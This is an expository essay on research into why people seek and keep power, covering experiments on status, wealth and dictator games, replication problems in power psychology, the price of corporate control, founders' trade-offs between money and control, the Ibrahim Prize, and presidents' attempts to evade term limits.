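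These surveys can't show whether wealth increases the desire for it, because people who want money badly may be more likely to earn it. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which participants imagined starting a new life in a fictional society called Bimboola. They randomly assigned participants to a wealthy or a less wealthy group. The wealthy group picked a mansion, a sports car and a luxury trip, while the others picked a shabby house, an old car and an outing such as half a day of window-shopping. The wealthy group then reported a stronger desire for wealth. They were also more likely to agree that their wealth defined who they were, and Wang and colleagues think this is why they wanted more.

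Participants who had just picked out a mansion may have answered as they thought a mansion-owner would. They had also been shown what more money could buy. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that people stop wanting wealth once they have it. The desire for wealth may depend on the gap between rich and poor as well as on how much each person has. In *Restless in an Unequal World*, which included experiments with 321 and 596 participants, Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2022) conclude that economic inequality strengthens the desire for both wealth and status.

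### The price of giving power up

Unlike the studies on status and wealth, *Incumbency, Generosity and the Valuation of Power* (Foster, Nagler and Thornton, 2021) gave people power and then tested how much it was worth to them. The researchers recruited 128 students in Sydney to play a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who has to accept the decision. The instructions called the players "rectangle" and "circle" to avoid suggesting power. Students practised both roles for five rounds. The researchers then randomly assigned each student one role for a final round and let them trade roles before playing it.

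Each receiver stated the most he would pay to become a dictator, and each dictator stated the least she would accept to become a receiver. After allowing for differences between the students, Foster and colleagues estimate that dictators asked for about 40 to 50 experimental dollars (A$4 to A$5) more than receivers offered. That gap is at least a third of the 120 experimental dollars that students in the poorer group had for the final round. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the dictators are unlikely to have been keener on power than the receivers to begin with.

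People ask more for many things they own than others will pay for them. Earlier experiments found this gap, called the endowment effect, with mugs, pens, chocolate bars and household chores. Owning a mug makes people reluctant to sell it, but it does not make them want more mugs. Similarly, the dictator game shows that people become attached to a position within minutes, but it does not show that they want a higher one. The prices they put on their roles also include any money they expected to gain or lose by switching, so the prices do not measure the value of power alone.

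The gap was larger for students in the richer group, who had twice as much money to control. This matches the delegation game, where people valued decisions more when the stakes were higher. The gap was smaller among generous students, falling by about 58 cents for every dollar they had given on average in the practice rounds. For a student in the poorer group who had given away 50 dollars, half of her practice money, the gap would have been only about 11 to 21 dollars.

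Generous dictators asked about as much to give up the role as other dictators did, so the main results do not show that generous people find it easier to give up power. The gap between asking and offering prices was smaller among generous people because generous receivers offered more for the role, perhaps so that they could give money away. People who gave more asked less for the role only in a separate analysis of those who were dictators in the final round.

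Feeling powerful may even make people less attached to their possessions. Foster and colleagues cite a study by Chan and Saqib in which people who felt powerful asked less for a keychain, a gift card and an iPhone case, and offered more for them, which reversed the usual pattern of sellers asking more than buyers offer. Managers with more power also seem more willing to share it, according to research by Sanne Feenstra and Janka Stoker on 700 readers of a Dutch management magazine, reported in the University of Groningen's *Self-governing often fails as managers are afraid of losing power*.

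This is the opposite of what we would expect if having power always made people cling to it more tightly. It fits Hobbes's idea that people hold on to power because they feel insecure, since sharing power weakens a weak manager's position further. But a powerful manager may also find sharing easier because she can give away much of her power and remain in charge, whereas Foster's dictators had to keep all of theirs or give it all up.

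### People who would rather have less

Some people want less power than they could have. In van Dijke and Poppe's experiments, participants who were far more powerful than the other person reduced their power over that person. Neither Mulder's theory nor the idea that people generally love power would predict this. Some of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants likewise paid to avoid deciding between strangers.

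One reason is responsibility. Leach and colleagues cite research in which people became more aware of the drawbacks of power when researchers drew attention to the responsibility that comes with it. Trust may be another. In the dictator game, students who thought most people can be trusted valued being the dictator less, though the result was only marginally significant. Foster and colleagues suggest that trusting people are content to let others handle the money.

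A low position can also be comfortable. In the studies that Leach and colleagues combined, people who recalled having no control over others felt far more autonomous (by 1.13 standard deviations) than people who recalled being controlled. Someone who turns down a promotion to remain a specialist may be protecting a freedom that the promotion would take away, and does not necessarily want to take orders.

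Others may stop wanting high rank because they find competing for it painful. In Jordan and Mahadevan's study, students who became more insecure and withdrawn (a pattern psychologists call vulnerable narcissism) tended to want less status afterwards, although this result too depended on which questionnaire was used. Their wish for status weakened even though they had not gained any. Low ambition therefore does not always mean satisfaction, and the wish for status might return if the person's confidence did.

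### Can autonomy reconcile the evidence?

The two sides would be easy to reconcile if autonomy satisfied the wish for power but influence did not. Inesi's participants wanted power less when they had choices, which are a form of autonomy. In the studies by Anderson, Wang and their colleagues, the people who wanted more of what they had were people who had gained status or imaginary wealth, but no more freedom from other people's decisions. If this explanation is right, people who are rich, secure and free should have little further interest in power.

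The economists' experiments show that some people would still want power over others even if everyone had complete control over their own lives. Most players in Gidseg's game bought power more than once, although they had no autonomy to gain, and many of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants paid to decide between strangers.

The wish for influence might itself be easy to satisfy. Lammers and colleagues found that gaining influence did not reduce the desire for power, either because most participants never wanted influence or because they wanted it without limit. The results for autonomy support the first explanation for people on average, but a minority may still want influence without limit.

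Gidseg's repeat buyers don't show whether getting power satisfies the wish for it, because only one round determined a pair's earnings. A player who wanted power just once still had reason to buy it in every round, in case that round counted. A better test would first identify people who pay to decide for strangers, then give some of them real authority for a few weeks and others more freedom in their own work. If getting power satisfies the wish for it, the people given authority should then be willing to pay less for more of it. If autonomy satisfies that wish for everyone, the drop should appear among the people given more freedom instead.

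### The people who have most power

Research on people who already hold great power is rare, but a Dutch survey included some senior executives. Lammers, Stoker and others asked highly educated readers of the careers magazine *Intermediair* about their desire for power, and more than 1,000 replied. According to Boom Management, a Dutch publisher, people without staff, junior managers and middle managers wanted power about equally, while chief executives and board members wanted it markedly less.

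This contradicts Mulder's prediction that desire rises towards the top. *Power is not addictive*, a report on Tilburg University's news site Univers, gives the researchers' explanation that people at the top have the freedom they wanted, so they care less about power. Leach and colleagues also cite some evidence from Lammers's 2016 research that autonomy rises at the very top of an organisation, where people have nobody above them to give them orders. But Lammers and Stoker worked on both projects, so the two findings are not independent.

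The survey compared different people at one time, so the executives may have differed from the middle managers before they were promoted. The executives had also already reached the top, so a chief executive who says she doesn't want more power may mean that there is little more to get in her company. She might still fight hard if the board tried to remove her.

Critics also doubt that executives answered honestly. Mulder thought powerful people habitually deny wanting power, and named three Dutch politicians who had done so at the height of their careers. Lammers and Stoker acknowledged that executives might have given socially acceptable answers, but argued that middle managers would have had the same reason to. That is only partly convincing, because admitting to wanting power may be more embarrassing for someone who already has a lot of it. Manfred Kets de Vries, a leadership professor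 at the business school INSEAD, disagreed with Lammers and Stoker. He wrote in an email that the wish to give acceptable answers seriously distorts surveys on sensitive subjects such as power, and that his own years of clinical research had shown something quite different.

Ralf Knegtmans, a Dutch headhunter who recruits executives, believed that most people at the top strongly desire power or influence. He had known chief executives of an older generation who felt like nobodies once they retired, when they had to do their own shopping and no one looked up to them any more. They seem to have missed their status at least as much as their power, and wealth had not replaced what they lost.

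The participants in the other studies are even less like the people who compete to run countries. In the new recall experiment by Leach and colleagues, 243 of the 298 participants were women and the average age was 19. Students can remember running a club or looking after a younger brother, but not commanding an army or dismissing a rival. They lose little when their power ends, whereas a ruler who steps down may face prison. An hour-long experiment also cannot reproduce twenty years of being obeyed by everyone around them.

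A larger sample of the same kind would not solve this problem, because the people who matter most may be very rare. If one person in a thousand has a wish for power that nothing satisfies, a study of 128 students, such as the one in Sydney, would have only about a 12% chance of including at least one such person. If it did, that student's answers would barely change the average.

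## How does holding power change the people who hold it?

To test Russell's claim that experiencing power makes people love it more, researchers need to give power to randomly chosen people. Psychologists have run hundreds of such experiments since the early 2000s, but most tested whether power makes people feel better, act more boldly or pay less attention to others. Any of these changes could affect how a leader responds to a proposal to share control, even if the leader's desire for power stays the same.

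### What psychologists expect power to do

The most influential account is approach-inhibition theory, which the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003. Powerful people have more money, praise and opportunities within reach, and fewer people can punish or obstruct them. Keltner and colleagues argued that these conditions activate the behavioural approach system, the brain processes that direct people towards rewards. They therefore expected powerful people to feel more cheerful, notice opportunities, judge quickly and do what they feel like doing. People without power face more threats and depend on the goodwill of others, which, according to the theory, activates a separate system for inhibition. Keltner and colleagues expected them to feel more anxious, watch for danger, think carefully and hold back.

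Suppose a department head thinks of a joke during a meeting and tells it. A trainee who thinks of the same joke looks at the faces around the table and keeps quiet. The department head may also fail to notice that her joke has upset him, because his mood affects her life far less than hers affects his.

Social distance theory, which Joe Magee and Pamela Smith set out in 2013, builds on this unequal dependence. Powerful people need others less, so they feel more distant from them, and people think more abstractly about whatever feels distant. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017), a review of research since 2003, describes an earlier version of the idea, in which abstract thinking helps powerful people grasp the gist of a problem and ignore the details. The two theories can make opposite predictions about self-control. For example, we would expect a powerful person on a diet to eat cake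 if power mainly makes rewards more tempting, but to refuse it if power makes her think about her long-term aims.

Power might also remove people's reasons for restraint without changing their aims. A man who has hidden his bad temper from his boss for years may start shouting at his staff once he becomes a boss himself. Guinote contrasts the old idea that power lets people act at will with her own view that it changes them by making them pursue their goals with more energy and focus. She thinks these goals usually come from the job or from the person's existing inclinations, and that powerful people give them priority over pleasures such as food and sex.

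An organisation can protect itself by choosing its leaders well if power only reveals character, but if power changes character, even well-chosen leaders may need watching.

### Giving people power for an hour

Researchers give volunteers power in several ways. In one experiment that Guinote describes, participants judged internship applications, and half of them believed their opinion would count for 30% of the final decision. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From Power to Action*, gave some participants a more commanding role. Everyone filled in a leadership questionnaire, and the researchers said they used the answers to pick managers but actually chose them at random. Each manager expected to direct one or two builders in making a Lego model, evaluate their work in private and decide how to divide $15 with them.

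Before the building began, everyone played a hand of blackjack on a computer, supposedly for a different study. They held 16 points and the dealer was showing a 10. A player in this position usually loses, but taking another card improves the odds. More than two thirds of professional players still decline one, apparently because they would regret going over 21 more than losing to the dealer. Twelve of the 13 managers took a card (92%), compared with 11 of the 19 builders (58%). Among 17 people who had no role, 59% took one, so power seems to have made the managers bolder, while the builders seem to have been no more timid than usual.

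The managers had power over other people, but their decisions would also determine their own bonus. Galinsky and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether control over others or control over one's own outcomes had made the difference.

Another method, used in the studies by Leach and colleagues, is to ask participants to write about a time when they had power over somebody or were in somebody's power. In Galinsky and colleagues' second experiment, participants then went alone into a room where a fan was blowing straight at their chair, without knowing whether they were allowed to touch it. Of those who had recalled having power, 69% moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 42% of the others. In a third experiment, people who had recalled having power were more likely to act, whether acting meant taking money from a shared fund or contributing to one. Power therefore seemed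 to encourage both selfish and generous acts.

The memory task became one of the most common ways to study power, but these early results were fragile. If one fewer manager had taken a card, or one fewer person in the high-power group had touched the fan, the difference between high and low power in that experiment would not have been statistically significant.

### Does power stop people seeing another point of view?

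*Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a later paper by Galinsky and other colleagues, became well known for a simple test of whether people take an onlooker's point of view. Participants recalled having or lacking power, then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to an onlooker. They were also more likely to forget that other people did not share their knowledge. For example, they might assume that the reader of a sarcastic email would notice the sarcasm.

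Larger studies have mostly failed to replicate these effects. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and adapted it for online participants in Britain and the United States. Only the online American sample leaned in the expected direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. Its 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.33, which is consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

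Many Labs 3 (Ebersole et al., 2016), a project in which about 20 research groups ran the same experiments, tested the claim about other people's knowledge more decisively. The original study had found a standardised difference of 0.77 between people with high and low power. Among 2,969 new participants, the difference was 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10, so even the highest plausible value was about an eighth of the original. Only one group found a significant effect in the predicted direction, which is roughly what chance would produce.

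In 2025, Cummins repeated a 2011 experiment on power and sympathy for other people's troubles. This replication also found no significant difference between the 136 people in the powerful condition and the 129 in the powerless one, according to *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, an entry in the replication database of the open-science organisation FORRT. Years in charge may still make a person less attentive to others, but short laboratory experiments provide little evidence that power has this effect.

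### Breaking rules, striking poses and inventing data

One possible reason for these failures is that remembering power does not always make people feel powerful. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* by asking 100 Americans to recall having or lacking power, then to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. On average, the two groups did not differ reliably. But among people who found their memory easy to retrieve, those who recalled having power were 1.3 points more accepting of speeding than those who recalled lacking it. Among people who found it hard, those who recalled having power seemed less accepting, though that difference could have been chance. The pattern was the same when 146 people answered how quickly they would obey a landlord who wanted them to move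 out.

Lammers and colleagues argue that people who struggle to remember having power take the difficulty as a sign that they don't have much. That is plausible, but people who remember power easily may simply have more of it in daily life, and they may differ from the others in many ways. To rule this out, the researchers asked another group to recall either two times they had power, which is easy, or eight, which is hard. This experiment measured only how confident people felt, so the objection still applies to the results on rules. Also, people who say that speeding is acceptable may not speed themselves.

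Findings about body posture have replicated even less well. In 2010, Dana Carney and colleagues reported that standing or sitting in an expansive "power pose" for two minutes raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people more willing to gamble. Garrison and colleagues repeated the experiment and also had some participants look straight ahead and others look at the floor, as they explain in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Neither posture nor gaze affected whether people gambled, and the expansive pose made them feel less powerful, according to FORRT's *Power Posing*. That database lists three replications, two that failed and one that had mixed results.

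Carney said in 2016 that she no longer believed in the effect. Körner and Schütz, who co-wrote a 2022 review of posture experiments, are a little more positive. In another article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they conclude that expansive postures can make people feel better but do not affect their physiology, and that any effect on behaviour is uncertain. Schultheiss's finding that hormones change after contests does not depend on this research, because his participants won or lost against a real opponent.

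Fraud has added to the doubts. The question about speeding came from a 2010 paper co-written by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who lost his post at Tilburg University in 2011 for inventing data. His papers may still contain sound data collected by co-authors, but they need independent confirmation more than most. In one of them, Stapel, Lammers and Stoker distinguished influence over others from freedom from others' influence. They concluded that both increase people's tendency to pursue rewards but have opposite effects on stereotyping.

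*Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated the study with 295 people instead of 113. The effect on stereotyping partly reappeared, but the effect on the pursuit of rewards did not. A reply on behalf of the original team, *Social and Personal Power*, attributes the difference to a change in the instructions and argues that the new results largely support the old ones. If the replication is right, neither social nor personal power made people bolder.

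### Does power embolden, or does powerlessness inhibit?

Even a result that replicates can mislead if the experiment has no neutral group. The fan experiment compared only people who recalled having power over someone with people who recalled someone having power over them, so remembering power may have made the first group bold, or remembering powerlessness may have made the second group timid. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) examined 399 published studies and found that 64% had this design. In just over half of those studies, the researchers attributed the result to high power alone, which the design cannot justify, while only 6% attributed it to low power.

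If the main effect comes from powerlessness, much of the boldness of powerful people is just how people behave when nobody is intimidating them. Giving everyone more autonomy would then make people bolder without giving anyone power over others. The blackjack experiment had a neutral group, and its results favoured high power as the main cause, but with only 13 managers it cannot settle the question.

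Schaerer and colleagues ran two larger experiments with an additional group whose members had equal power. People with little power took less action than people with a lot, as the approach-inhibition theory predicts. But both were equally inclined to treat other people as instruments, valuing them for their usefulness. Schaerer and colleagues think unequal relationships encourage this on both sides, since an employer sees an employee as a source of labour and the employee sees the employer as a source of income. If so, some of the coldness people attribute to having power comes from the inequality itself and affects subordinates too.

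### What happens when researchers combine the studies

The largest review of this research is more favourable than the replications would suggest. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University, combined 1,712 results from 269,534 participants and found the theory well supported. Power was linked more strongly to pursuing rewards than to reduced caution. It seemed to affect behaviour mainly by changing how people felt, and less by changing how they thought.

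That emphasis on feeling may explain why the large review supports the theory even though prominent experiments failed. In the experiments by Lammers and colleagues, recalling power made people more confident on average but did not reliably make them more disobedient or more tolerant of speeding. Expansive postures also seem to affect mood more clearly than behaviour. The failed experiments on perspective-taking tested how accurately people think about others, which is less central to the theory than confidence or the pursuit of rewards. However, many of the studies in the review had no neutral group, and combining them does not correct this.

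*Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) combines 245 samples from research published between 2003 and 2023, including many Chinese studies, and gives a better idea of how much power affects behaviour. Power correlated at 0.20 with acting to gain rewards and at −0.14 with holding back. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people, so knowing that someone has power tells us rather little about how boldly they will act. The link was about as strong for useful behaviour, such as speaking up and innovating (0.21), as for harmful behaviour, such as dishonesty and aggression (0.19).

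Wei and Jiao also separated the power people hold from the power they feel they have. Felt power accounted for 89% of the variation in reward-seeking that the two together explained, and actual position for 11%. Among people who felt equally powerful, those in higher positions held back more. A chief executive who feels constrained by her board may therefore act more cautiously than a team leader who feels in command.

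Wei and Jiao counted recalled episodes and laboratory roles as felt power, so their comparison of felt power with actual position was partly a comparison of laboratory experiments with real jobs. Effects are usually easier to detect in a laboratory. In surveys, a confident person may also report both more influence and bolder behaviour, which would make felt power look more important than it is. Still, the weak results for actual position should make us cautious about applying the laboratory findings to people who run companies or countries.

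### Who has the power, and who can object

Power seems to affect people differently. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares it to caffeine because it strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has. His review links power to helping others and speaking up, and also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. He advises companies to select and train people carefully before promoting them.

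If Sabey is right, studies of generosity should disagree with one another and show little effect on average. Zhu, He and Sun (2024) found roughly this in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*. In one of their analyses, of 105 results, the average standardised effect of temporary power on helpful behaviour was −0.09, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.10. The individual results varied far more widely than that interval suggests. Power may compare more favourably with status. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) concludes that power encourages helpful acts more than status does, and it deliberately looks at acts that could not improve a person's standing.

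How power changes people depends partly on their values. *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field by Sturm and Antonakis (2013), points out that power usually gives people a sense of entitlement but does not always make them behave badly. It cites an experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh in which power made people more generous if they already tended to care about others' needs. It also cites work by DeCelles and colleagues on moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Power made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish.

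Good character may not keep people from misusing power when they hold it for longer. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and others published experiments in which leaders divided money between themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves by shrinking the total. Leaders with more followers, or more ways of taking money, did this more, and those with both a lot of power and high testosterone at the start did it most. Honest people took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. These results are hard to explain if power only reveals character, though a game with small sums cannot show how a person would change over a career.

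Keltner and colleagues also predict that powerful people will be more restrained when they have to account for their actions. Galinsky and colleagues describe studies of US Supreme Court justices by Gruenfeld and a colleague that offer some indirect support. When reasoning about policy, justices in a unanimous group were more single-minded than those in a majority that faced vocal dissent, who were more likely to weigh the arguments for and against each option. Chief justices were also more single-minded. The studies looked at real office-holders making highly consequential decisions, but unanimous cases may be easier, and a judge who has no dissent to answer has less reason to discuss the other side.

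Wei and Jiao found that feeling powerful was more strongly linked to acting boldly in countries where people readily accept hierarchy. They suggest that power frees its holders from more constraints there because subordinates seldom challenge authority.

Power can improve a relationship. Körner (2023), in *Advances on Personal Sense of Power*, found that people in romantic couples who felt more powerful were more forgiving, and so were their partners. How powerful people felt predicted the quality of their relationship better than their formal position in it did. These couples had chosen to be together and either partner could leave, which is seldom true of rulers and the people they rule.

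### From boldness to holding on

There is fairly good evidence that feeling powerful makes people more confident, weaker evidence that it makes them act more boldly, and still weaker evidence that power makes them inattentive to others. Most of these experiments did not test whether power makes its holders cling to it. The 2025 meta-analysis tested power's effects on attention, thinking, emotion and behaviour, but the wish to keep power was not among its main outcomes. The high price that the dictators in Sydney asked to give up their role is more direct evidence of that wish than participants' willingness to take a card at blackjack.

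Boldness could make leaders more or less likely to keep power. If Guinote is right that power makes people pursue their existing goals more energetically, a president who cares most about staying in office will fight harder to stay, while one who entered politics to pass a single law may push it through and then leave. The approach-inhibition theory also predicts that powerful people notice threats less than others do, so some leaders may lose power through carelessness.

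Power might still make people reluctant to give it up, even without making them love it more. Körner found that power increased overconfidence and had a small effect on people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. An overconfident minister could sincerely believe that any successor would ruin the country. The sense of entitlement that Sturm and Antonakis describe could have a similar effect if someone who has held a post for ten years comes to feel that it belongs to them. No amount of money would change either belief, because the minister thinks that handing over power would harm everyone, and the person who feels entitled to the post may take an offer to buy it as an insult.

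Nearly all of this research also concerns power that nobody is trying to take away. Keltner and colleagues expected powerful people to behave differently when their position was unstable or under threat. Leaders usually have to decide whether to give up power when someone is already challenging them, and by then they may be closer to the anxious vigilance of powerless people than to the confidence of volunteers given power in an experiment.

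## Do rulers and company founders give up money to keep control?

The people who paid for power in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment gave up 14p on average. Company owners and presidents sometimes choose between money and control with far more to lose and after years in charge. But their positions also bring other benefits, which no experimenter has removed, so their choices are harder to interpret.

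### The price of a controlling block

A shareholder who owns enough of a company to choose its directors can get things that other shareholders can't, which economists call the private benefits of control. These might include a company jet, contracts for the owner's other businesses, or the enjoyment of being in charge. Researchers can rarely observe them directly, because an owner who takes money from a company will try to hide it.

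Economists can see what people pay for control. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and somebody buys a controlling block of 35 million for $14 each. After the sale is announced, the other shares trade at $10. Every share pays the same dividend, so the buyer has paid an extra $4 a share, or $140 million, for control. That is 14% of the company's market value of $1 billion. Economists use the price after the announcement because it includes any gain investors expect from better management, which goes to all shareholders, not just the buyer.

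*Private benefits of control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2004) applied this method to 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries. Control was worth 14% of a company's value on average, ranging from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The value can be negative because the owner has a great deal of money tied up in one company, and may lose his reputation or face legal claims if it fails.

The figures for single countries are uncertain. In their 2002 working paper, Dyck and Zingales valued control at 65% in Brazil and 2% in Australia. They report that the economist Tatiana Nenova valued it at 23% in both countries by comparing the prices of shares that carry different numbers of votes. They attribute such differences to the companies that her method leaves out. The value of control also changes over time. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, found that it had fallen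 significantly by 1999 to 2007.

Dyck and Zingales doubt that "the pure pleasure of command" could explain premiums of many millions of dollars for control. A controlling owner can enrich himself without obviously breaking the law, for example by having the company sell its products cheaply to another firm he owns. According to Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control*, insiders at Russian oil companies diverted a large fraction of profits in this way.

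Differences between countries support this explanation. Control was worth less where companies complied with tax law, where more people read newspapers and where the law protected small shareholders. It was worth more when the buyer came from a country with weak protection for investors. If buyers were mainly paying for the pleasure of giving orders, tax compliance should make little difference to the price.

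In 14 of the places studied, including the United States, Britain and France, control was worth 3% of a company's value or less. This is a rough guide to what people will pay for control when they can't easily divert company money to themselves, though it still includes the value of legitimate business advantages. For a $10 billion company, 3% is $300 million, which would be a lot to pay for the enjoyment of control alone. The method also leaves out owners who love control so much that they never sell.

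### Rich founders and founders who stay in charge

Founders of new companies also face a choice between money and control. Lew Cirne founded the American software company Wily Technology in 1997, and gave investors three of its five board seats as he raised money. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) describes how the board then replaced him as chief executive with someone who had stronger business skills. The company sold for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could never have made it so valuable himself, but he deeply regretted the decisions that led to his replacement. At his next company, New Relic, he had no co-founder, used his own money for as long as he could, and kept both the top job and control of the board.

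The business professor Noam Wasserman had described this as a choice between being "rich" and being "king" in an earlier article, *The founder's dilemma* (2008). To measure the trade-off, he used surveys of 6,130 private American companies in technology and the life sciences from 2005 to 2012. He gave a company one point if a founder was still chief executive, and another if founders and other insiders held more than half the board seats. He took each company's value from its latest funding round.

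Companies were worth less when their founders kept more control. Wasserman reports that each kind of control the founders kept reduced a company's value by 17.1% to 22.0%, but his coefficients of −0.158 and −0.199 on a logarithmic scale mean reductions of 14.6% and 18.0%. The published percentages are how much more a company was worth when its founders kept one fewer kind of control. If the two kinds have equal effects, a company whose founders kept both was worth 27% to 33% less than one whose founders kept neither.

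The lower estimate comes from following the same companies over time, so lasting differences between them, such as a better original idea, can't explain it. But a company's prospects can also change. When a product starts to sell well, investors will pay more for shares, and the founder may need an experienced chief executive to manage the growth. Wasserman accepts that cause and effect could run in either direction. He found no reliable trade-off in companies up to two years old, perhaps because the founder is often the best person to run a company at that stage.

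The study also measured the value of companies rather than the wealth of their founders. Suppose a founder owns half of her company, and giving up one point of control would make it worth 22% more. If she keeps her half, she becomes 22% richer. But if new investors take enough shares to bring her stake below 41%, she becomes poorer. A founder who wants only money may therefore have good reason to keep control.

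Some founders may not realise that they are giving anything up. A founder who believes that nobody else could run the company as well expects to make more money by staying. Wasserman notes that early success can make founders overconfident. The disputes at AI companies are ambiguous in the same way. Researchers could test this explanation by asking founders beforehand what their company would be worth with and without them in charge. Only founders who expected it to be worth less with them in charge, and expected to be poorer as a result, would knowingly be giving up money for control.

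Diverted money probably matters less in the companies Wasserman surveyed than in Brazil's large companies. The median company in his survey had 26 employees and had raised $7 million, which doesn't leave much to divert.

Founders who knowingly give up money often seem to do so for autonomy. The founder of Steria, an information-technology company, refused outside investors because he wanted "to remain independent and master of his own destiny", and the company grew much more slowly as a result. Wasserman also cites research on Massachusetts Institute of Technology graduates who had started technology companies, which found that they were motivated more by independence and challenge than by financial gain. Founders who want autonomy don't necessarily enjoy directing employees, and might be just as happy working alone.

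Cirne chose control at his second company, after his first had sold for a large sum. This fits the idea that people pay more for control as they get richer. But he had also learned that investors could replace him, so he may have wanted protection from them more than before.

### A prize for leaving office

Nobody can legally sell a presidency, so researchers can't measure its value from a market price. The closest thing to an offer to buy one is the Ibrahim Prize for Achievement in African Leadership, which the Sudanese-British billionaire Mo Ibrahim launched in 2006. It rewards leaders who brought positive change and left office peacefully (Ben Yedder, 2026, *Evidence-based guide to quality African leadership*).

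When the Mo Ibrahim Foundation launched its prize, it offered each winner $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. Someone who won at 65 and lived to 85 would get $7 million. The foundation also offered $200,000 a year for the first ten years for good causes that the winner supported.

Ibrahim explained the idea to The Independent, a British newspaper. Western leaders such as Tony Blair could expect to earn millions from lectures and company boards, he said, "but our guys have no life after office". In *Leading man*, an interview in Philanthropy Age, he gave the example of Pedro Pires, who had no house or car when he stepped down as president of Cape Verde in 2011. Pires called a taxi and took his family to stay at his mother's apartment.

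From 2007 to 2024, the committee awarded the main prize six times:

- Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique (2007)
- Festus Mogae of Botswana (2008)
- Pedro Pires of Cape Verde (2011)
- Hifikepunye Pohamba of Namibia (2014)
- Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia (2017)
- Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger (2020)

The Mo Ibrahim Foundation also gave Nelson Mandela an honorary award in 2007. Nobody won in the other 12 years, including every year from 2021 to 2024. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2025) announced in March 2025 that there was no winner for 2024.

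A year without a winner does not mean that every leader chose power over the prize money by refusing to leave office. In 2012, a spokesperson said that the committee had considered several eligible candidates and found none good enough, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The prize also offers nothing to the rulers who cling hardest to power. Winners must have come to power democratically, served the term their constitution allows and shown exceptional leadership (Africanews, 2017). A general who seized power in a coup can't qualify by retiring, and neither can a president who has already overstayed. Even a good president can't be sure of winning, and she won't find out until she has given up office. If she puts her chances at one in five, the $5 million is worth $1 million to her on average.

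The prize may also be too small. Fox News quoted a critic who said that money was no issue for leaders who could siphon off public funds throughout their rule. A ruler who can take public money loses that income when he gives up power, so refusing $5 million doesn't show that he values power for itself. The same problem arises with controlling blocks in Brazil.

The six awards aren't evidence that the prize works, either. Chissano left office in 2005, before the prize existed. Sirleaf left after two terms, but MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, notes that she could not run again. To measure the prize's effect, researchers would have to compare how often African leaders left office on time before and after 2006, and check whether the rate changed in the same way elsewhere.

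Ibrahim has given different accounts of the prize's purpose. Fox News reports that he designed it partly to address leaders' reluctance to give up power, but he told the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian that it "is not a bribe" and simply recognises high standards. In *African Leaders’ Eyes on the Prize*, published by Project Syndicate, the economist Jeffrey Frankel asks whether it would be so bad if the prospect of winning kept a leader honest.

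The foundation says the prize should also let winners go on contributing their expertise to Africa's problems and the world's. Mogae campaigned against HIV/AIDS, supported the peace process in South Sudan and later chaired the prize committee, according to allAfrica's *Statement on the Passing of H.E. Festus Gontebanye Mogae*. So even if a president retired to win the prize, we wouldn't know whether the money or the honour and continued influence had made up for his loss of power.

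### How many presidents try to stay?

Term limits show more clearly how often presidents cling to office, because they set a date by which a president should leave. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), the legal scholar Mila Versteeg and colleagues found that about a third of presidents worldwide who reached the end of their final term since 2000 tried to stay. Most tried to amend the constitution, while others asked a court to reinterpret it, postponed the election or installed a successor they hoped to control. About a third of the attempts failed, usually because of public resistance.

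Most presidents who reached their term limit did not try to evade it. Some were no doubt content to leave, but others may have wanted to stay and seen no chance of success.

Leaving office can be dangerous, but the danger depends heavily on how a leader leaves. The political scientists Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza built Archigos, a database that records what happened to national leaders in the year after they lost office. Most leaders removed by force went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed. Few who left by regular means, such as losing an election or reaching a term limit, suffered any of these.

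Leaders who retire on schedule mostly govern countries where former presidents are safe, and most of them haven't jailed or killed their opponents. Their experience is therefore weak evidence that a frightened president should retire on schedule. A dictator who has jailed and killed opponents can't expect to be treated like a retired president of Botswana.

### Four reasons for refusing to leave

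Hobbes thought people seek more power to protect what they have. The fate of fallen leaders makes this a serious alternative to the idea that rulers love power for itself. Other rulers may stay in power for a cause, or because relatives, generals and business partners would lose their positions if they left. These explanations predict different responses to an offer of safety and a comfortable pension.

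| Reason for staying | Response to the offer | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys power | Refuses | Another post with real authority |
| Fears prison or death | Accepts, if the promise is believable | Foreign guarantees or exile |
| Wants to protect a cause | Refuses | A successor who shares the cause |
| Faces pressure from dependants | Wants to accept, but they resist | Protection and income for them too |

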